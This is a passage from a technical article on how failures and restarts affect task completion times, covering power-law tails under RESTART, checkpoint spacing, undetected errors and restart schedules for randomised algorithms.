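To cover cases where no single power links the two distributions, Asmussen and colleagues sorted tails into two classes. In the first, the chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−ct^k). This class includes the exponential (k = 1) and the tail of the normal distribution (k = 2). In the second class, the chance falls like a power of t. The theorem gives the rough form of the completion-time tail for each combination:

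- If lengths and failure times are both in the first class, the logarithm of the tail is proportional to a power of ln x. With the same k for both, the result is a power tail. If k is larger for the lengths, the tail falls faster than any power. If k is smaller for the lengths, it falls more slowly than any power.
- If both have power tails, X has a power tail too, and its index is that of the lengths divided by that of the failure times.
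- If lengths have a power tail and failure times are in the first class, the tail of X falls only like a power of ln x, and the mean is infinite.
- If lengths are in the first class and failure times have a power tail, the tail of X is roughly e^(−x^c), with c between 0 and 1. It is still heavy, but the mean and variance are finite.

The table shows sixteen examples from Asmussen's slides, without constants and with the exponent of the power tail set to 2. The columns give the chance that a job's length exceeds t, and the rows give the chance that an attempt survives to t.

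| Attempt survives to t | Lengths: e^(−t²) | Lengths: e^(−t) | Lengths: e^(−√t) | Lengths: 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−t²) | 1/x | e^(−√(ln x)) | e^(−(ln x)^(1/4)) | 1/ln x |
| e^(−t) | e^(−(ln x)²) | 1/x | e^(−√(ln x)) | 1/(ln x)² |
| e^(−√t) | e^(−(ln x)⁴) | e^(−(ln x)²) | 1/x | 1/(ln x)⁴ |
| 1/t² | e^(−√x) | e^(−x^(1/3)) | e^(−x^(1/5)) | 1/x |

The mean is always infinite above the diagonal, where job lengths have the heavier tail, and all moments are finite below it. The diagonal entries are 1/x because the two tails are equal there, but different constants would give a different index. With a constant hazard and exponential lengths, for instance, the index depends on the ratio λ_F/λ.

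The first three combinations follow from the rough argument used earlier, which estimates the tail as the chance that a job is so long that an attempt succeeds at most about once in x tries. The argument fails for the fourth combination. Suppose job lengths are exponential with a mean of one hour, and an attempt survives to t hours with chance 1/t² for t above 1. A job that takes 1,000 hours on average is about 22 hours long, and the chance of a job at least that long is e^(−22). A ten-hour job takes only about 190 hours on average, but has a chance of about e^(−5) of taking more than 1,000 hours. Since the chance of a job at least ten hours long is e^(−10), the combined chance is about e^(−15), more than a thousand times larger than e^(−22). In this combination, the slowest jobs are therefore moderately long ones that fail unusually many times.

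Jelenković and Tan found the border between these two regimes. Let 1/Φ(n) be the fraction of jobs that need at least n attempts on average. If ln Φ(n) grows more slowly than e^(√(ln n)), the chance that a job actually needs more than n attempts is also roughly 1/Φ(n), in the sense that the logarithms agree. If it grows faster, random variation in the number of attempts has too large an effect for the rough argument to work. Their result for the fourth combination is also more precise than that of Asmussen and colleagues, who identified the exponent c but not the constant in front of x^c.

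### Equal distributions and a proof by ranking

Asmussen and colleagues prove the power law with almost no calculation for the case where job lengths and failure times have the same distribution. They credit a remark by Clive Anderson with prompting the argument.

A job with exactly n failures involves n + 2 independent draws from one distribution: the length L, the n failure times that were too short, and the failure time that was long enough. For exactly n failures to occur, the last failure time must be the largest of these numbers and L the second largest. Every ranking of the draws is equally likely, so the chance of this is 1/((n + 2)(n + 1)). Summing over all larger numbers of failures gives

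P(more than n failures) = 1/(n + 2).

The mean number of failures is the sum of these chances over all n, which is infinite. A job that fails very many times must be long, so its failed attempts last about E[U] on average. The tail of X is therefore close to E[U]/x. This result holds for any continuous distribution with a finite mean, whether its tail is light or heavy.

Asmussen and colleagues call this case a curiosity, because there is no reason why job lengths and failure times should have the same distribution. But the ranking argument extends to cases that are easier to interpret. Suppose L has the distribution of the smallest of k draws from the failure-time distribution, so that P(L > t) = S(t)^k. With a constant hazard, this means exponential lengths with a mean 1/k times the mean time between failures. The first n attempts all fail if the k draws behind L are the k largest of n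 + k draws, which has the chance

k! n! / (n + k)!.

For large n this is close to k!/n^k. The tail index is therefore k, the number of draws that must all exceed the n failure times, and the factor k! is the gamma function Γ(1 + k) in the general formula.

### The same result for networks

Jelenković and Tan reached the power law from a different problem, the number of times a network must send a piece of data before it arrives intact. They counted attempts first and worked out the total time afterwards. Given the length, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is (1 − S(L))ⁿ. If P(L > t) = S(t)^α, let V be the chance that a new job would be longer than L. V is uniform between 0 and 1 for any continuous distribution of lengths, and S(L) = V^(1/α). The chance that the first n attempts all fail is then

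E[(1 − S(L))ⁿ] ≈ E[e^(−nS(L))] = E[e^(−nV^(1/α))] ≈ Γ(1 + α)/n^α.

Completion times can have a power-law tail even when file lengths have a very light one. Suppose file lengths and connection times both follow the upper half of a normal distribution, with scales σ_L and σ_U. Very large files are then much rarer than under an exponential distribution, but so are very long connections. The tail index of the completion time is (σ_U/σ_L)², and the mean completion time is infinite if the scales are equal.

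Longer pieces of data are more likely to fail in transmission, and under RESTART a failed piece is the same length when the network tries again. A failed attempt is therefore evidence that the piece is long and that the next attempt will fail too. *Distribution of the Number of Retransmissions of Bounded Documents* (Jelenković and Skiani, 2012) reports that engineers had traditionally expected the number of retransmissions to follow a geometric distribution, which has a light tail. That would be right if every piece had the same chance of failing.

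Wang and Lu's exponential limit is consistent with the power law because their model draws a new random amount of work for each attempt, as under REPLACE. A job therefore cannot stay long through hundreds of failures.

### Servers that only slow down

The power tail can appear even when failures only slow a machine down. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues studied a server that alternates between full speed and a slower speed a. Failures end full-speed periods at rate f, and repairs end slow periods at rate r. Every change of speed, including the return to full speed, sends the current job back to the start.

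A job of length t finishes within a full-speed period with chance e^(−ft). In a slow period it needs t/a hours, so the chance is e^(−rt/a). For very long jobs the larger of these chances is what counts, and it has the smaller rate. If job lengths have an exponential tail with rate λ_F, the tail index of the completion time is therefore

α = λ_F / min(f, r/a).

Running the server slowly during repairs, instead of stopping it, can make the tail lighter, but the tail still follows a power law. Suppose that, on average, jobs take two hours at full speed, failures come after one hour, and repairs take ten hours. If the server stopped during repairs, α would be 1/2 and the mean completion time would be infinite. If it runs at half speed instead, long jobs can finish during repairs, and α rises to 2.5. If repairs averaged fifteen minutes, running at half speed would not change α, because a long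 job is even less likely to finish in a slow period than in a full-speed one.

### What a maximum length changes

Real jobs usually have a maximum length. Jelenković and Skiani mention data packets of at most 1,500 bytes and e-mail attachments of at most about 25 megabytes. With a maximum length b, the tail must eventually fall exponentially, because even the longest job has a positive chance of success on each attempt. In practice, it matters how far out the exponential decline begins.

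Jelenković and Skiani took a length distribution without a limit, removed all lengths above b, and found one approximation for both parts of the tail. When P(L > t) = S(t)^α before the cut, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is about

(α/n^α) ∫_c^∞ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz, with c = −n ln(1 − S(b)).

For small S(b), c is close to nS(b). While n is much smaller than 1/S(b), the lower limit of the integral is close to zero, and the formula gives the same power law as without a maximum. Once n is much larger than 1/S(b), the integral shrinks exponentially. The tail therefore changes from a power law to exponential decay at around 1/S(b) attempts, the mean number that a job of the maximum length needs.

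If the hazard is constant and the maximum job length is eight half-lives, S(b) is 1/256, so the power law extends to about 256 attempts. For α = 1, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is exactly (1 − S(b))ⁿ/(n + 1). The table compares two maximum job lengths with the case of no maximum.

| Attempts that all fail | No maximum | Maximum of eight half-lives | Maximum of four half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
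| 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 21 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 149 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 256 | 1 in 257 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 3.8 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10³¹ |

In a record of a few hundred jobs, a maximum job length of eight half-lives would look almost the same as no maximum, because only about one job in 700 fails more than 256 times. A maximum of four half-lives would be obvious in the same record.

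Jelenković and Skiani checked their approximation against simulations with at least a hundred million samples each, and found the curves indistinguishable. The simulations included exponential lengths with α = 2 and α = 1/2. In another set, they kept the maximum length at 8 and α at 4, and changed only the shape of the two distributions. With tails like e^(−√t), 1/S(b) is about 2, so the power law is barely visible. With exponential tails it is about 7, and with tails like that of the normal distribution it is about nine million. Lighter tails extend the power law because an attempt is much less likely to survive to the maximum length.

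A maximum job length always makes the mean completion time finite, but not necessarily small. With α = 1 and a half-life of one hour, the mean is 6.6 hours for a maximum of eight hours and 14.6 hours for a maximum of sixteen. The mean grows much faster with the maximum if jobs are longer relative to the time between failures. With α = 1/2, the mean number of attempts is 16 for a maximum of eight half-lives and 256 for a maximum of sixteen. Checkpoints can set a similar maximum for each segment without excluding long jobs.

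## What checkpoints do to the mean, the spread and the tail

Checkpoints limit how much work a failure can destroy, and so turn one long restart problem into a series of short ones. Suppose a job saves its state after every τ hours of work, and each save takes c hours. A failure can also strike during a save, so each segment is a job under RESTART with a length of τ + c. With a constant hazard, the segments are independent and statistically identical. There are L/τ of them, and the restart mean applies to each:

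E[X] = (L/τ) (e^(λ(τ+c)) − 1)/λ.

If the spacing τ is fixed, the mean is proportional to the job length L. The mean still contains an exponential term, but that term now depends on the spacing, which one can choose. The table shows an eight-hour job with a half-life of one hour. The last column includes a save at the end of the final segment.

| Spacing | Mean, free saves (hours) | Standard deviation, free saves | Mean, three-minute saves |
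|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 368 | 361 | 368 |
| 4 hours | 43.3 | 26.3 | 44.9 |
| 2 hours | 17.3 | 5.7 | 18.1 |
| 1 hour | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| 30 minutes | 9.6 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| 15 minutes | 8.7 | 0.4 | 10.7 |
| 7.5 minutes | 8.4 | 0.2 | 11.9 |

A single checkpoint halfway through cuts the mean time by almost nine tenths. When saves take time, the best spacing between checkpoints is roughly √(2c/λ), here about 23 minutes. In *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues call this the Young/Daly formula, after Young, who first derived it, and Daly, who refined it.

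Loading a checkpoint after a failure may also take time, and another failure can interrupt the loading. *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals* (2019) treats a recovery of length R as a task that restarts from scratch whenever a failure interrupts it. A segment has e^(λ(τ+c)) − 1 failures on average, and recovering from each takes (e^(λR) − 1)/λ on average. Including this recovery time multiplies the segment's mean time by e^(λR). A ten-minute recovery would therefore increase the mean time of every checkpointed job in the table by 12%, whatever the spacing between checkpoints.

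### Why the spread shrinks

Let Y be the time that one segment takes when saves are free. If the first attempt fails after u hours, Y is u plus the time for a fresh start on the same segment. Averaging the square of Y over the first attempt gives

E[Y²] = τ² e^(−λτ) + ∫₀^τ E[(u + Y)²] λe^(−λu) du.

Expanding the square, solving for E[Y²] and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

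Var(Y) = (e^(2λτ) − 2λτ e^(λτ) − 1)/λ².

For short segments, the variance of the time to finish one segment is close to λτ³/3, because a segment fails with probability about λτ and the square of the lost time averages τ²/3.

Since the segments are independent, their variances add. A job with K segments has K times the mean of one segment but only √K times its standard deviation, so the spread relative to the mean falls as 1/√K. One hourly segment has a mean of 1.44 hours and a standard deviation of 0.69 hours, or 48% of the mean. This falls to 17% for eight segments and 5% for eighty. An 80-hour job with hourly checkpoints takes 115 hours on average, with a standard deviation of about six hours. Under RESTART, the standard deviation approaches the mean as jobs get longer, so long jobs are the least predictable.

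Checkpoints also change the shape of the distribution. With many checkpoints, the completion time is a sum of many independent segments and is close to normally distributed, while the completion time of a long job under RESTART is close to exponential. For the eight-hour job, the 95th percentile is about 15 hours with hourly checkpoints and 1,090 hours without checkpoints.

Dividing the same job more finely reduces both the lost time and its spread. With short segments, the mean lost time is about λLτ/2 and the variance is about λLτ²/3, so the mean and the standard deviation both fall in proportion to τ. The smaller spread matters most when many jobs have to finish together. If a hundred processors each have an eight-hour part, the slowest takes about 18 hours on average with hourly checkpoints and about 12 with half-hourly ones. That saves six hours on the whole batch, compared with two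 on a single part. *Checkpointing Workflows à la Young/Daly Is Not Good Enough* (Benoit, Perotin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that the Young/Daly spacing minimises the mean time for one task, but the risk of a severe delay to at least one task grows when many run at once. Checkpointing each task more often may then help.

### A fixed number of checkpoints or a fixed spacing

A project plan might divide any job into eight stages and save the work after each stage. A timer might save the work every hour. For an eight-hour job the two designs are identical, but they differ more and more as jobs get longer. With a fixed number m of equal segments and free saves, the mean is

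E[X] = m (e^(λL/m) − 1)/λ.

The growth is still exponential in L, with the exponent divided by m. With a half-life of one hour:

| Job length (hours) | Mean with eight equal segments | Mean with hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 16 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| 40 | 358 | 57.7 |
| 80 | 11,800 | 115 |
| 160 | 12.1 million | 231 |

Splitting an 80-hour job into eight segments is far better than running it without checkpoints, which would take about 10²⁴ hours on average. But if the number of segments is fixed, the mean still grows exponentially with job length, because dividing a job into m segments has the same effect on the exponent as making the half-life m times as long. To keep the mean proportional to the job length, the number of segments must also grow in proportion to the job length.

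If the number of segments is fixed, the spread also stays large relative to the mean as the job gets longer. The time for each segment approaches an exponential distribution, so with m segments the standard deviation of the total approaches 1/√m of the mean, or about 35% for eight segments.

### Where to put a limited number of checkpoints

If a job allows only a few checkpoints, equal spacing gives the lowest mean under a constant hazard. The mean time for a segment rises more steeply as the segment gets longer, so evening out two unequal segments lowers the mean total time. Asmussen states a stronger result for any hazard that does not fall with the age of an attempt. For a given number of checkpoints that take no time, equal spacing minimises the chance of exceeding any given time, as well as the mean, and any placement is at least as good as RESTART.

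In his slides, he also ranks every fixed placement ahead of a random one, which is true far out in the tail but not for the mean. For the eight-hour job, the mean is 43 hours with one checkpoint halfway, 130 hours with one at a uniformly random moment, and 364 hours with one fixed at the end of the first minute.

The longest segment determines how fast the probability of a long completion time falls far out in the tail. With hourly checkpoints the decay rate is 2λ, the same as for a one-hour job, instead of λ/250 for the undivided eight-hour job. With K equal segments there is also a factor of x^(K−1), because any of them may cause the delay. Randomly placed checkpoints barely change the decay rate, since they may all fall close together near one end of the job.

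Many jobs cannot save at an arbitrary moment. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues distinguish programs that can save at any time from those made of indivisible tasks, which can save only when a task ends. If the eight-hour job has hourly checkpoints except during one indivisible three-hour step, its mean completion time rises from 11.5 to 17.3 hours, and that step accounts for more than half of the total.

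If the hazard falls during an attempt, a checkpoint can increase the mean time a job takes. Asmussen gives the example of a job of length 2 that can fail only during the first half of an attempt. Suppose the hazard corresponds to a half-life of one hour during the first hour and is zero after that. A two-hour job then takes 2.44 hours on average under RESTART. If it saves after one hour and the failure mechanism starts afresh at each checkpoint, the mean rises to 2.89 hours, because failure is now as likely in the second hour as in the first. This could happen if saving required a reboot, but not if the hazard still depended on the time since the run began.

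Equal spacing is also not the best choice when the hazard falls. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that Weibull and lognormal distributions fit processor failures better than the exponential does. In a Weibull distribution with a falling hazard, failures concentrate early in an execution, so checkpoints should get further apart as the work goes on. Nobody knows the best placement for such distributions, but according to the survey, equal spacing based on the average failure rate is good enough in many cases.

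### What happens to the power-law tail

When job lengths vary, using a fixed number of checkpoints has qualitatively different effects from using a fixed spacing between them. If job lengths are exponentially distributed with rate λ_F, completion times under RESTART have a power tail with index α = λ_F/λ.

With m equal segments, each segment has an exponential length with rate mλ_F, so the time to complete one segment has a power tail with index mα. The whole job has the same tail index. Its tail cannot be lighter, because the job takes at least as long as its first segment. It cannot be heavier, because a job that takes more than x hours must have at least one segment that takes more than x/m hours. The probability of that is at most m times the probability for one segment, which is again a constant divided by x^(mα).

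Asmussen's slides give a different index, α + m − 1, so that each checkpoint would add one to it. The two agree when α is 1, but otherwise the printed formula cannot be right. With m equal segments, the mean completion time is

E[X] = 1/(λ_F − λ/m),

and it is finite only if mα is greater than 1. For α = 1/2 and one checkpoint halfway, the mean is infinite, whereas an index of 1.5 would make it finite.

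Fixed spacing removes the power tail. Every segment has the same maximum length, so the time for each has an exponential tail. The number of segments also has an exponential tail, because long jobs are exponentially rare. The total time, which sums the segment times, therefore has an exponential tail too. Asmussen proves this for exponential job lengths and for others with a similar tail. The table compares several designs, assuming that saving takes no time, jobs average one hour and failures occur every 1.5 hours on average.

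| Checkpoints | Mean (hours) | Tail of the completion time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Power, index 1.5 |
| One, halfway through the job | 1.5 | Power, index 3 |
| Three, a quarter of the job apart | 1.2 | Power, index 6 |
| At random times, one an hour on average | 1.5 | Power, index 3 |
| Every hour | 1.35 | Exponential |

Three checkpoints per job give a slightly lower mean than hourly checkpoints, because they also divide the many jobs that take less than an hour. But under hourly checkpoints the chance of exceeding 100 hours is below one in 10²⁵, compared with one in 410 without checkpoints. Placing the three checkpoints at the quarter points also requires knowing the job's length in advance, which hourly checkpoints don't.

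The difference is greater when failures are more frequent. If the mean job length is five times the mean time between failures, α is 0.2. Dividing each job into four or five equal segments still leaves the mean completion time infinite, but placing checkpoints at any fixed spacing makes it finite.

Checkpoints cannot remove a power tail in the job lengths. If the chance that a job exceeds t hours falls like 1/t^α, completion times with checkpoints at fixed intervals have a power tail with the same index α, according to Asmussen. A very long job has so many segments that the random variation averages out, leaving a completion time close to a constant times the job's length. This tail is still much lighter than under RESTART, where it falls only like a power of ln t. The earlier example with power-tailed job lengths had a mean length of two hours and failures every ten hours. Without checkpoints,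 the mean completion time was infinite, and one job in 14,000 took more than a million hours. Hourly checkpoints would reduce the mean to about 2.1 hours, and only about one job in 900 billion would take more than a million hours.

### Checkpoints at random times

A program that saves only when it reaches a convenient point has checkpoints at irregular intervals. The average interval can then be misleading, because within one long gap the program behaves like a task without checkpoints, and each failure sends it back to the start of the gap.

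If checkpoints occur at random at a constant rate β, the gaps between them are exponential. If job lengths are also exponential, with rate λ_F, each gap ends at a checkpoint or at the end of the job, at a total rate of β + λ_F, so the tail index of the completion time is (β + λ_F)/λ. In the table's example of random checkpoints, an average of one checkpoint an hour raises the index from 1.5 to 3, but the completion time still has a power tail.

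Even for jobs of a fixed length, random gaps between checkpoints can make the mean completion time grow exponentially with length again. A job of length L has no checkpoint at all with probability e^(−βL), and such a job takes about e^(λL)/λ hours on average. If checkpoints are less frequent than failures, these jobs alone make the overall mean grow exponentially with L. For an 80-hour job with a half-life of one hour, the mean is 173 hours with a checkpoint every two hours, but about 95 million hours if checkpoints come at random, once every two hours on average.

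Extremely rare cases account for almost all of that mean, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical job takes. The longest gap between checkpoints in such a job has a median of about eight hours, and a gap of that length takes roughly 400 hours on average to complete. A typical job with random checkpoints therefore takes several times, rather than half a million times, as long as one with regular checkpoints.

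### Checkpoints in programs with loops

The natural place for a checkpoint in a modular program is the end of a module. Lipsky, Doran and Gokhale (2011), in *Checkpointing for the RESTART Problem in Markov Networks*, modelled a program as modules that pass control to one another with fixed probabilities and each run for an exponentially distributed time. They derived the mean, variance and tail index of the completion time under RESTART, then added a checkpoint after one module.

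If the program never returns to an earlier module, the checkpoint lowers the mean but does not change the tail index, because the slowest module determines how often very long jobs occur, and saving the state when a module ends does not shorten that module. If the program has loops, very long jobs can also come from repeating a loop many times. A checkpoint inside the loop saves the result of each pass, which can raise the tail index considerably.

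An AI agent that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again works in such a loop. Suppose each pass takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of fifteen minutes, and after each pass there is a three-in-four chance that another is needed. The job length is then exponential with a mean of one hour. If failures come every 1.5 hours on average, RESTART gives a tail index of 1.5 and a mean of three hours. Saving after each pass raises the index to 6 and lowers the mean to 1.2 hours. Saving only before or after the whole loop would leave the tail index at 1.5.

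Saving a checkpoint can itself make the tail heavier if the save time is long and unpredictable. In an example with seven modules by Lipsky and colleagues, the slowest module finishes at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time, and saving also takes an exponentially distributed time. The slower of the two determines the tail, so once saves average more than 1.25 units, they cause more of the extreme delays than the slowest module does.

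### The long-run share of useful work

Antonio Sodre, in *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing*, also applies the long-run share of useful work, or asymptotic efficiency, to work with checkpoints. With regular checkpoints, free saves and a constant hazard, the efficiency is the length of a segment divided by its mean completion time:

λτ / (e^(λτ) − 1).

With a half-life of one hour, it is 69% for hourly checkpoints and 84% for half-hourly ones.

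Sodre studied an endless task whose checkpoints are separated by random gaps. A failure is more likely in a long gap than in a short one, so repeated gaps are longer than average. Suppose the gaps are exponential with a mean of one hour, and the half-life is again one hour. Gaps with a failure average 1.59 hours, and gaps completed on the first try average 0.59 hours. The efficiency is 1 − λ/β, where λ is the failure rate and β is the checkpoint rate. Here it is 31%, less than half of what regular hourly checkpoints achieve.

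The efficiency is zero when these failure-prone gaps have a tail at least as heavy as that of the failure times. For exponentially distributed gaps, this happens when checkpoints are no more frequent than failures. If the gaps have a power tail and the hazard is constant, the efficiency is zero no matter how rare failures are. Work still advances in both cases, but over time the longest gaps so far take up nearly all the working time.

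The limiting efficiency can also depend on chance events at the start. In one of Sodre's examples, a series of jobs with exponential lengths of rate λ_F runs under RESTART on a machine whose failure rate is drawn once from two possible values and then stays fixed. If the higher failure rate is at least λ_F and the lower one is below it, the efficiency is zero on machines with the higher rate and positive on the others, so the average over all machines matches neither group's efficiency.

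Sodre also proved that, under certain conditions, runs that start at different checkpoints eventually resume from the same one. His model gives each checkpoint its own list of failure times, which applies to every run that starts or resumes there, so two runs that resume from the same checkpoint proceed identically from then on. A checkpoint is universal if every run that began at an earlier checkpoint eventually resumes from it. There are infinitely many universal checkpoints if the hazard is constant, the gaps are independent and the mean number of checkpoints passed between failures is finite.

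The proof counts the earlier starting points from which a run would pass a given checkpoint without resuming there. This number is always finite and returns to zero again and again, and whenever it is zero the checkpoint is universal. For hourly checkpoints and a half-life of one hour, one can work out how common they are. A run that starts j checkpoints earlier passes over the given one with a chance of 1/2^j. The chance that none of them does is

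(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.29.

So between a quarter and a third of the checkpoints are universal, and runs with different starting points soon merge.

### Mistakes that get saved

A crash is easy to detect, so the last checkpoint before it is usually sound. A mistake that comes to light later is harder to deal with. Suppose a verifier checks the work at the end of every segment, and only work that passes becomes a checkpoint. If the verifier is perfect and takes no time, each attempt at a segment lasts the full τ hours, and the mean completion time is

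E[X] = L e^(λτ).

For the eight-hour job with hourly checks, this is 16 hours, compared with 510 when the job saves nothing.

The result changes if the verifier misses some errors. Suppose it overlooks one error in ten, later segments build on the faulty work, and only a perfect check at the end of the job reveals the problem, so that everything has to be done again. With hourly segments and a half-life of one hour, 50% of attempts at a segment are correct and another 5% are faulty but pass. One saved segment in eleven is therefore faulty, and a job of n segments is sound with a chance of (10/11)ⁿ. The mean completion time is

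E[X] = (n/0.55) × 1.1ⁿ hours.

An eight-hour job takes about 31 hours on average, which may be acceptable, but an 80-hour job takes about 298,000 hours. Even with fixed checkpoint spacing, missed errors make the average time grow exponentially with job length again, because each one can force the job to discard its saved work.

The loss is much smaller if a late discovery sends the work back by only one segment. In Sodre's model, the work completes a segment and then goes on to the next one with probability 1 − p or returns to the previous one with probability p. Each net step forward takes 1/(1 − 2p) segments on average, so the efficiency is multiplied by 1 − 2p. If p is 10%, an efficiency of 69% drops to 55%, and the mean completion time of a long job still grows in proportion to its length. As p approaches one half, the work moves back almost as often as it moves forward, and the efficiency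 approaches zero.

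## When starting again is the better choice

Starting a task again can be faster than continuing it, but only if the new attempt may need less time than the old one. When a web page hangs, reloading it often brings it up at once. Occasionally restarting a program that searches for proofs or timetables often makes it finish sooner on average. These examples don't contradict the exponential growth and the power tail under RESTART, because those results apply to a job that has the same length on every attempt.

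### A fresh draw after every failure

REPLACE is the extreme case, because each attempt has a new length. The formula of Pal and Reuveni gives a mean completion time of E[min(L, U)] / P(L < U), where U is again the time to failure. With exponential lengths of rate λ_F and a constant hazard λ, attempts end at a total rate of λ_F + λ, and a fraction λ_F/(λ_F + λ) of them end in success. So

E[X] = [1/(λ_F + λ)] / [λ_F/(λ_F + λ)] = 1/λ_F,

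which is the mean length of one job. With one-hour jobs and 1.5 hours between failures, an attempt lasts 0.6 hours on average and succeeds 60% of the time, so the machine finishes one job per hour, as if it never failed. RESTART needs three hours per job.

However, the jobs the machine completes are shorter than the ones it drops, averaging 0.6 hours compared with 1.6 hours. About 5% of arriving jobs are longer than three hours, but only 0.7% of finished jobs are. In terms of useful work, the machine loses 40% of its time to failures, and the mean completion time doesn't reflect this loss.

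For any distribution of lengths, the two means are

REPLACE: E[X] = (1/E[e^(−λL)] − 1)/λ

RESTART: E[X] = (E[e^(λL)] − 1)/λ.

RESTART averages e^(λL) itself, which gives the rare long jobs an enormous weight. The mean under REPLACE is never larger.

Failures can even shorten the mean completion time under REPLACE if task lengths vary more than exponential ones do. Suppose nine tasks in ten take six minutes and the tenth takes 9.1 hours, so the mean is again one hour. With failures every 1.5 hours on average, the mean completion time is 17 minutes under REPLACE and 65 hours under RESTART. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues, crediting Gaver, also attribute the speedup to interruptions ending the long tasks. Their remark that heavy-tailed lengths are enough to make completion times heavy-tailed under REPLACE cannot be right when failures come at a constant rate, because no attempt outlasts the next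 failure.

### Stopping a randomised procedure on purpose

A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer, but its running time is random because it makes random choices. Restarting it on the same problem gives a new random running time, so the user gets the benefit of REPLACE without giving up the job.

Suppose each attempt to run an algorithm takes either one hour or 100 hours, with equal chances. Without restarts, the algorithm takes 50.5 hours on average. If the user stops every attempt that is still running after one hour and starts another, each attempt has a one in two chance of finishing, and the average drops to two hours. The chance of needing more than ten hours is then one in 1,024.

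In general, if T is the time an attempt would take when left alone, a fixed timeout t gives a mean of

E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t).

This mirrors the formula for RESTART, where the task length is fixed and the interruption comes at random. In the example, if the short outcome has probability p, the mean is 1/p hours with one-hour timeouts and 100 − 99p hours without them. The timeouts therefore reduce the mean whenever p is above 1/99.

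Restarting is the wrong choice if a job takes the same time on every attempt. If half of all jobs always take 100 hours, a one-hour timeout means that those jobs never finish. First attempts would look the same whether the length was fixed for each job or varied randomly between attempts, with half taking one hour and half taking 100. The only way to tell the difference is to attempt the same job more than once.

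### Choosing the timeout

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993) that someone who knows the distribution of T should use the same timeout for every attempt. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, give a short argument for this. Attempts are independent, so a failed one gives no information about the next, and the timeout that was best at first is still best. If T is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval, it is best to set no timeout, because stopping early only wastes time. But if an attempt takes i seconds with a probability proportional to 1/i², the mean without restarts is infinite, and a one-second timeout reduces it to about 1.6 seconds.

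Usually nobody knows the distribution. For this case Luby and his co-authors devised a universal schedule of timeouts,

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …,

in which every second timeout of a given length is followed by one twice as long. The schedule gives each length about the same total time. If the best fixed timeout would take m hours on average, the schedule needs to spend roughly m hours on that length, and it spends as much on each of about log₂ m other lengths. Its mean is therefore at most of the order of m log m. Luby and his co-authors also proved that no schedule can guarantee a better order without knowing the distribution.

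Ashur and Har-Peled add a simpler rule that draws each timeout t at random with probability proportional to 1/t². They also warn against the most obvious rule, lengthening the timeout by a constant factor after every failure. The table compares the rules for attempts that take either one hour or 100 hours.

| Rule | Mean if half of attempts take one hour | Mean if one in ten takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
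| Never stop an attempt | 50.5 | 90.1 |
| Stop every attempt after one hour | 2 | 10 |
| Universal schedule | 2.2 | 17.4 |
| Random timeouts | 4.7 | 33 |
| Doubling timeouts | 4.9 | 111 |

Doubling the timeout is worse than never stopping when short attempts are rare, because the time lost to a failed attempt rises faster than the chance of needing another one falls. With random timeouts, the mean total time would be infinite if the long attempts never ended, because the rule occasionally picks an enormous timeout. Ashur and Har-Peled's guarantee for this rule holds with high probability, so it doesn't rule out an infinite mean.

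Solvers for logic and scheduling problems use schedules of this kind, and *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies them to programs that plan a robot's movements by random sampling.

### When random restarts help

Restarts may also come at random. An enzyme that releases a molecule before it has converted it, for instance, has to begin the reaction again with another. If such restarts come at a low constant rate r, Pal and Reuveni show that the mean completion time is approximately

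E[T] + (r/2)(E[T]² − Var(T)).

The mean therefore falls if the standard deviation of T exceeds its mean, and rises if it is smaller.

Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain the criterion by comparing it with waiting for a bus. A passenger who arrives at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. The average wait can therefore be longer than the average gap. In the same way, a rare random restart usually interrupts a long attempt. The mean time that the interrupted attempt still had to run is

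E[T²] / (2E[T]) = (E[T]/2)(1 + Var(T)/E[T]²).

A fresh attempt takes E[T] on average. Restarting at a random moment during an attempt saves time on average if the expected time remaining in that attempt is longer than E[T], which happens exactly when the standard deviation of T exceeds its mean.

Suppose nine attempts in ten take one hour and the tenth takes 100. The mean is 10.9 hours, but an attempt that is running at a random moment has 45.9 hours left on average, so restarting at that moment saves an average of 35 hours. If each restart causes a delay, restarting still saves time if the delay averages less than 35 hours.

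Suppose a task is equally likely to take one hour or 100 hours. Its standard deviation is 49.5 hours, just below its mean of 50.5, so it narrowly fails the criterion, and a rare random restart adds an hour on average. Yet a one-hour timeout cuts the mean to two hours, and random restarts every 1.3 hours on average cut it to 4.3 hours. Pal and colleagues stress that a standard deviation below the mean rules out gains only from rare random restarts. Fixed timeouts or more frequent random restarts may still help.

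That is the best constant rate for the example, and at that rate the standard deviation is also 4.3 hours. In *Optimal stochastic restart renders fluctuations in first passage times universal*, Reuveni (2015) proved that the mean and standard deviation are equal at the best constant rate for any process, provided restarts take no time. At the best rate, a few more restarts neither help nor hurt, so the mean remaining time must equal the mean for a fresh start. By the bus argument, this happens only when the standard deviation equals the mean.

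The criterion also covers attempts with an infinite mean or variance, for which some small restart rate always lowers the mean. Reuveni's main example is a particle that wanders at random along a line in search of a target at distance d. It is certain to arrive, but the mean time is infinite because the particle sometimes strays very far in the wrong direction. If it returns to its starting point at rate r, the mean becomes

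(e^(d√(r/D)) − 1)/r,

where D measures how fast the particle spreads. The mean has almost the same form as the RESTART formula, and it too explodes when interruptions are frequent. But here it is also infinite when there are no interruptions, so the best rate lies in between, at about 2.5D/d².

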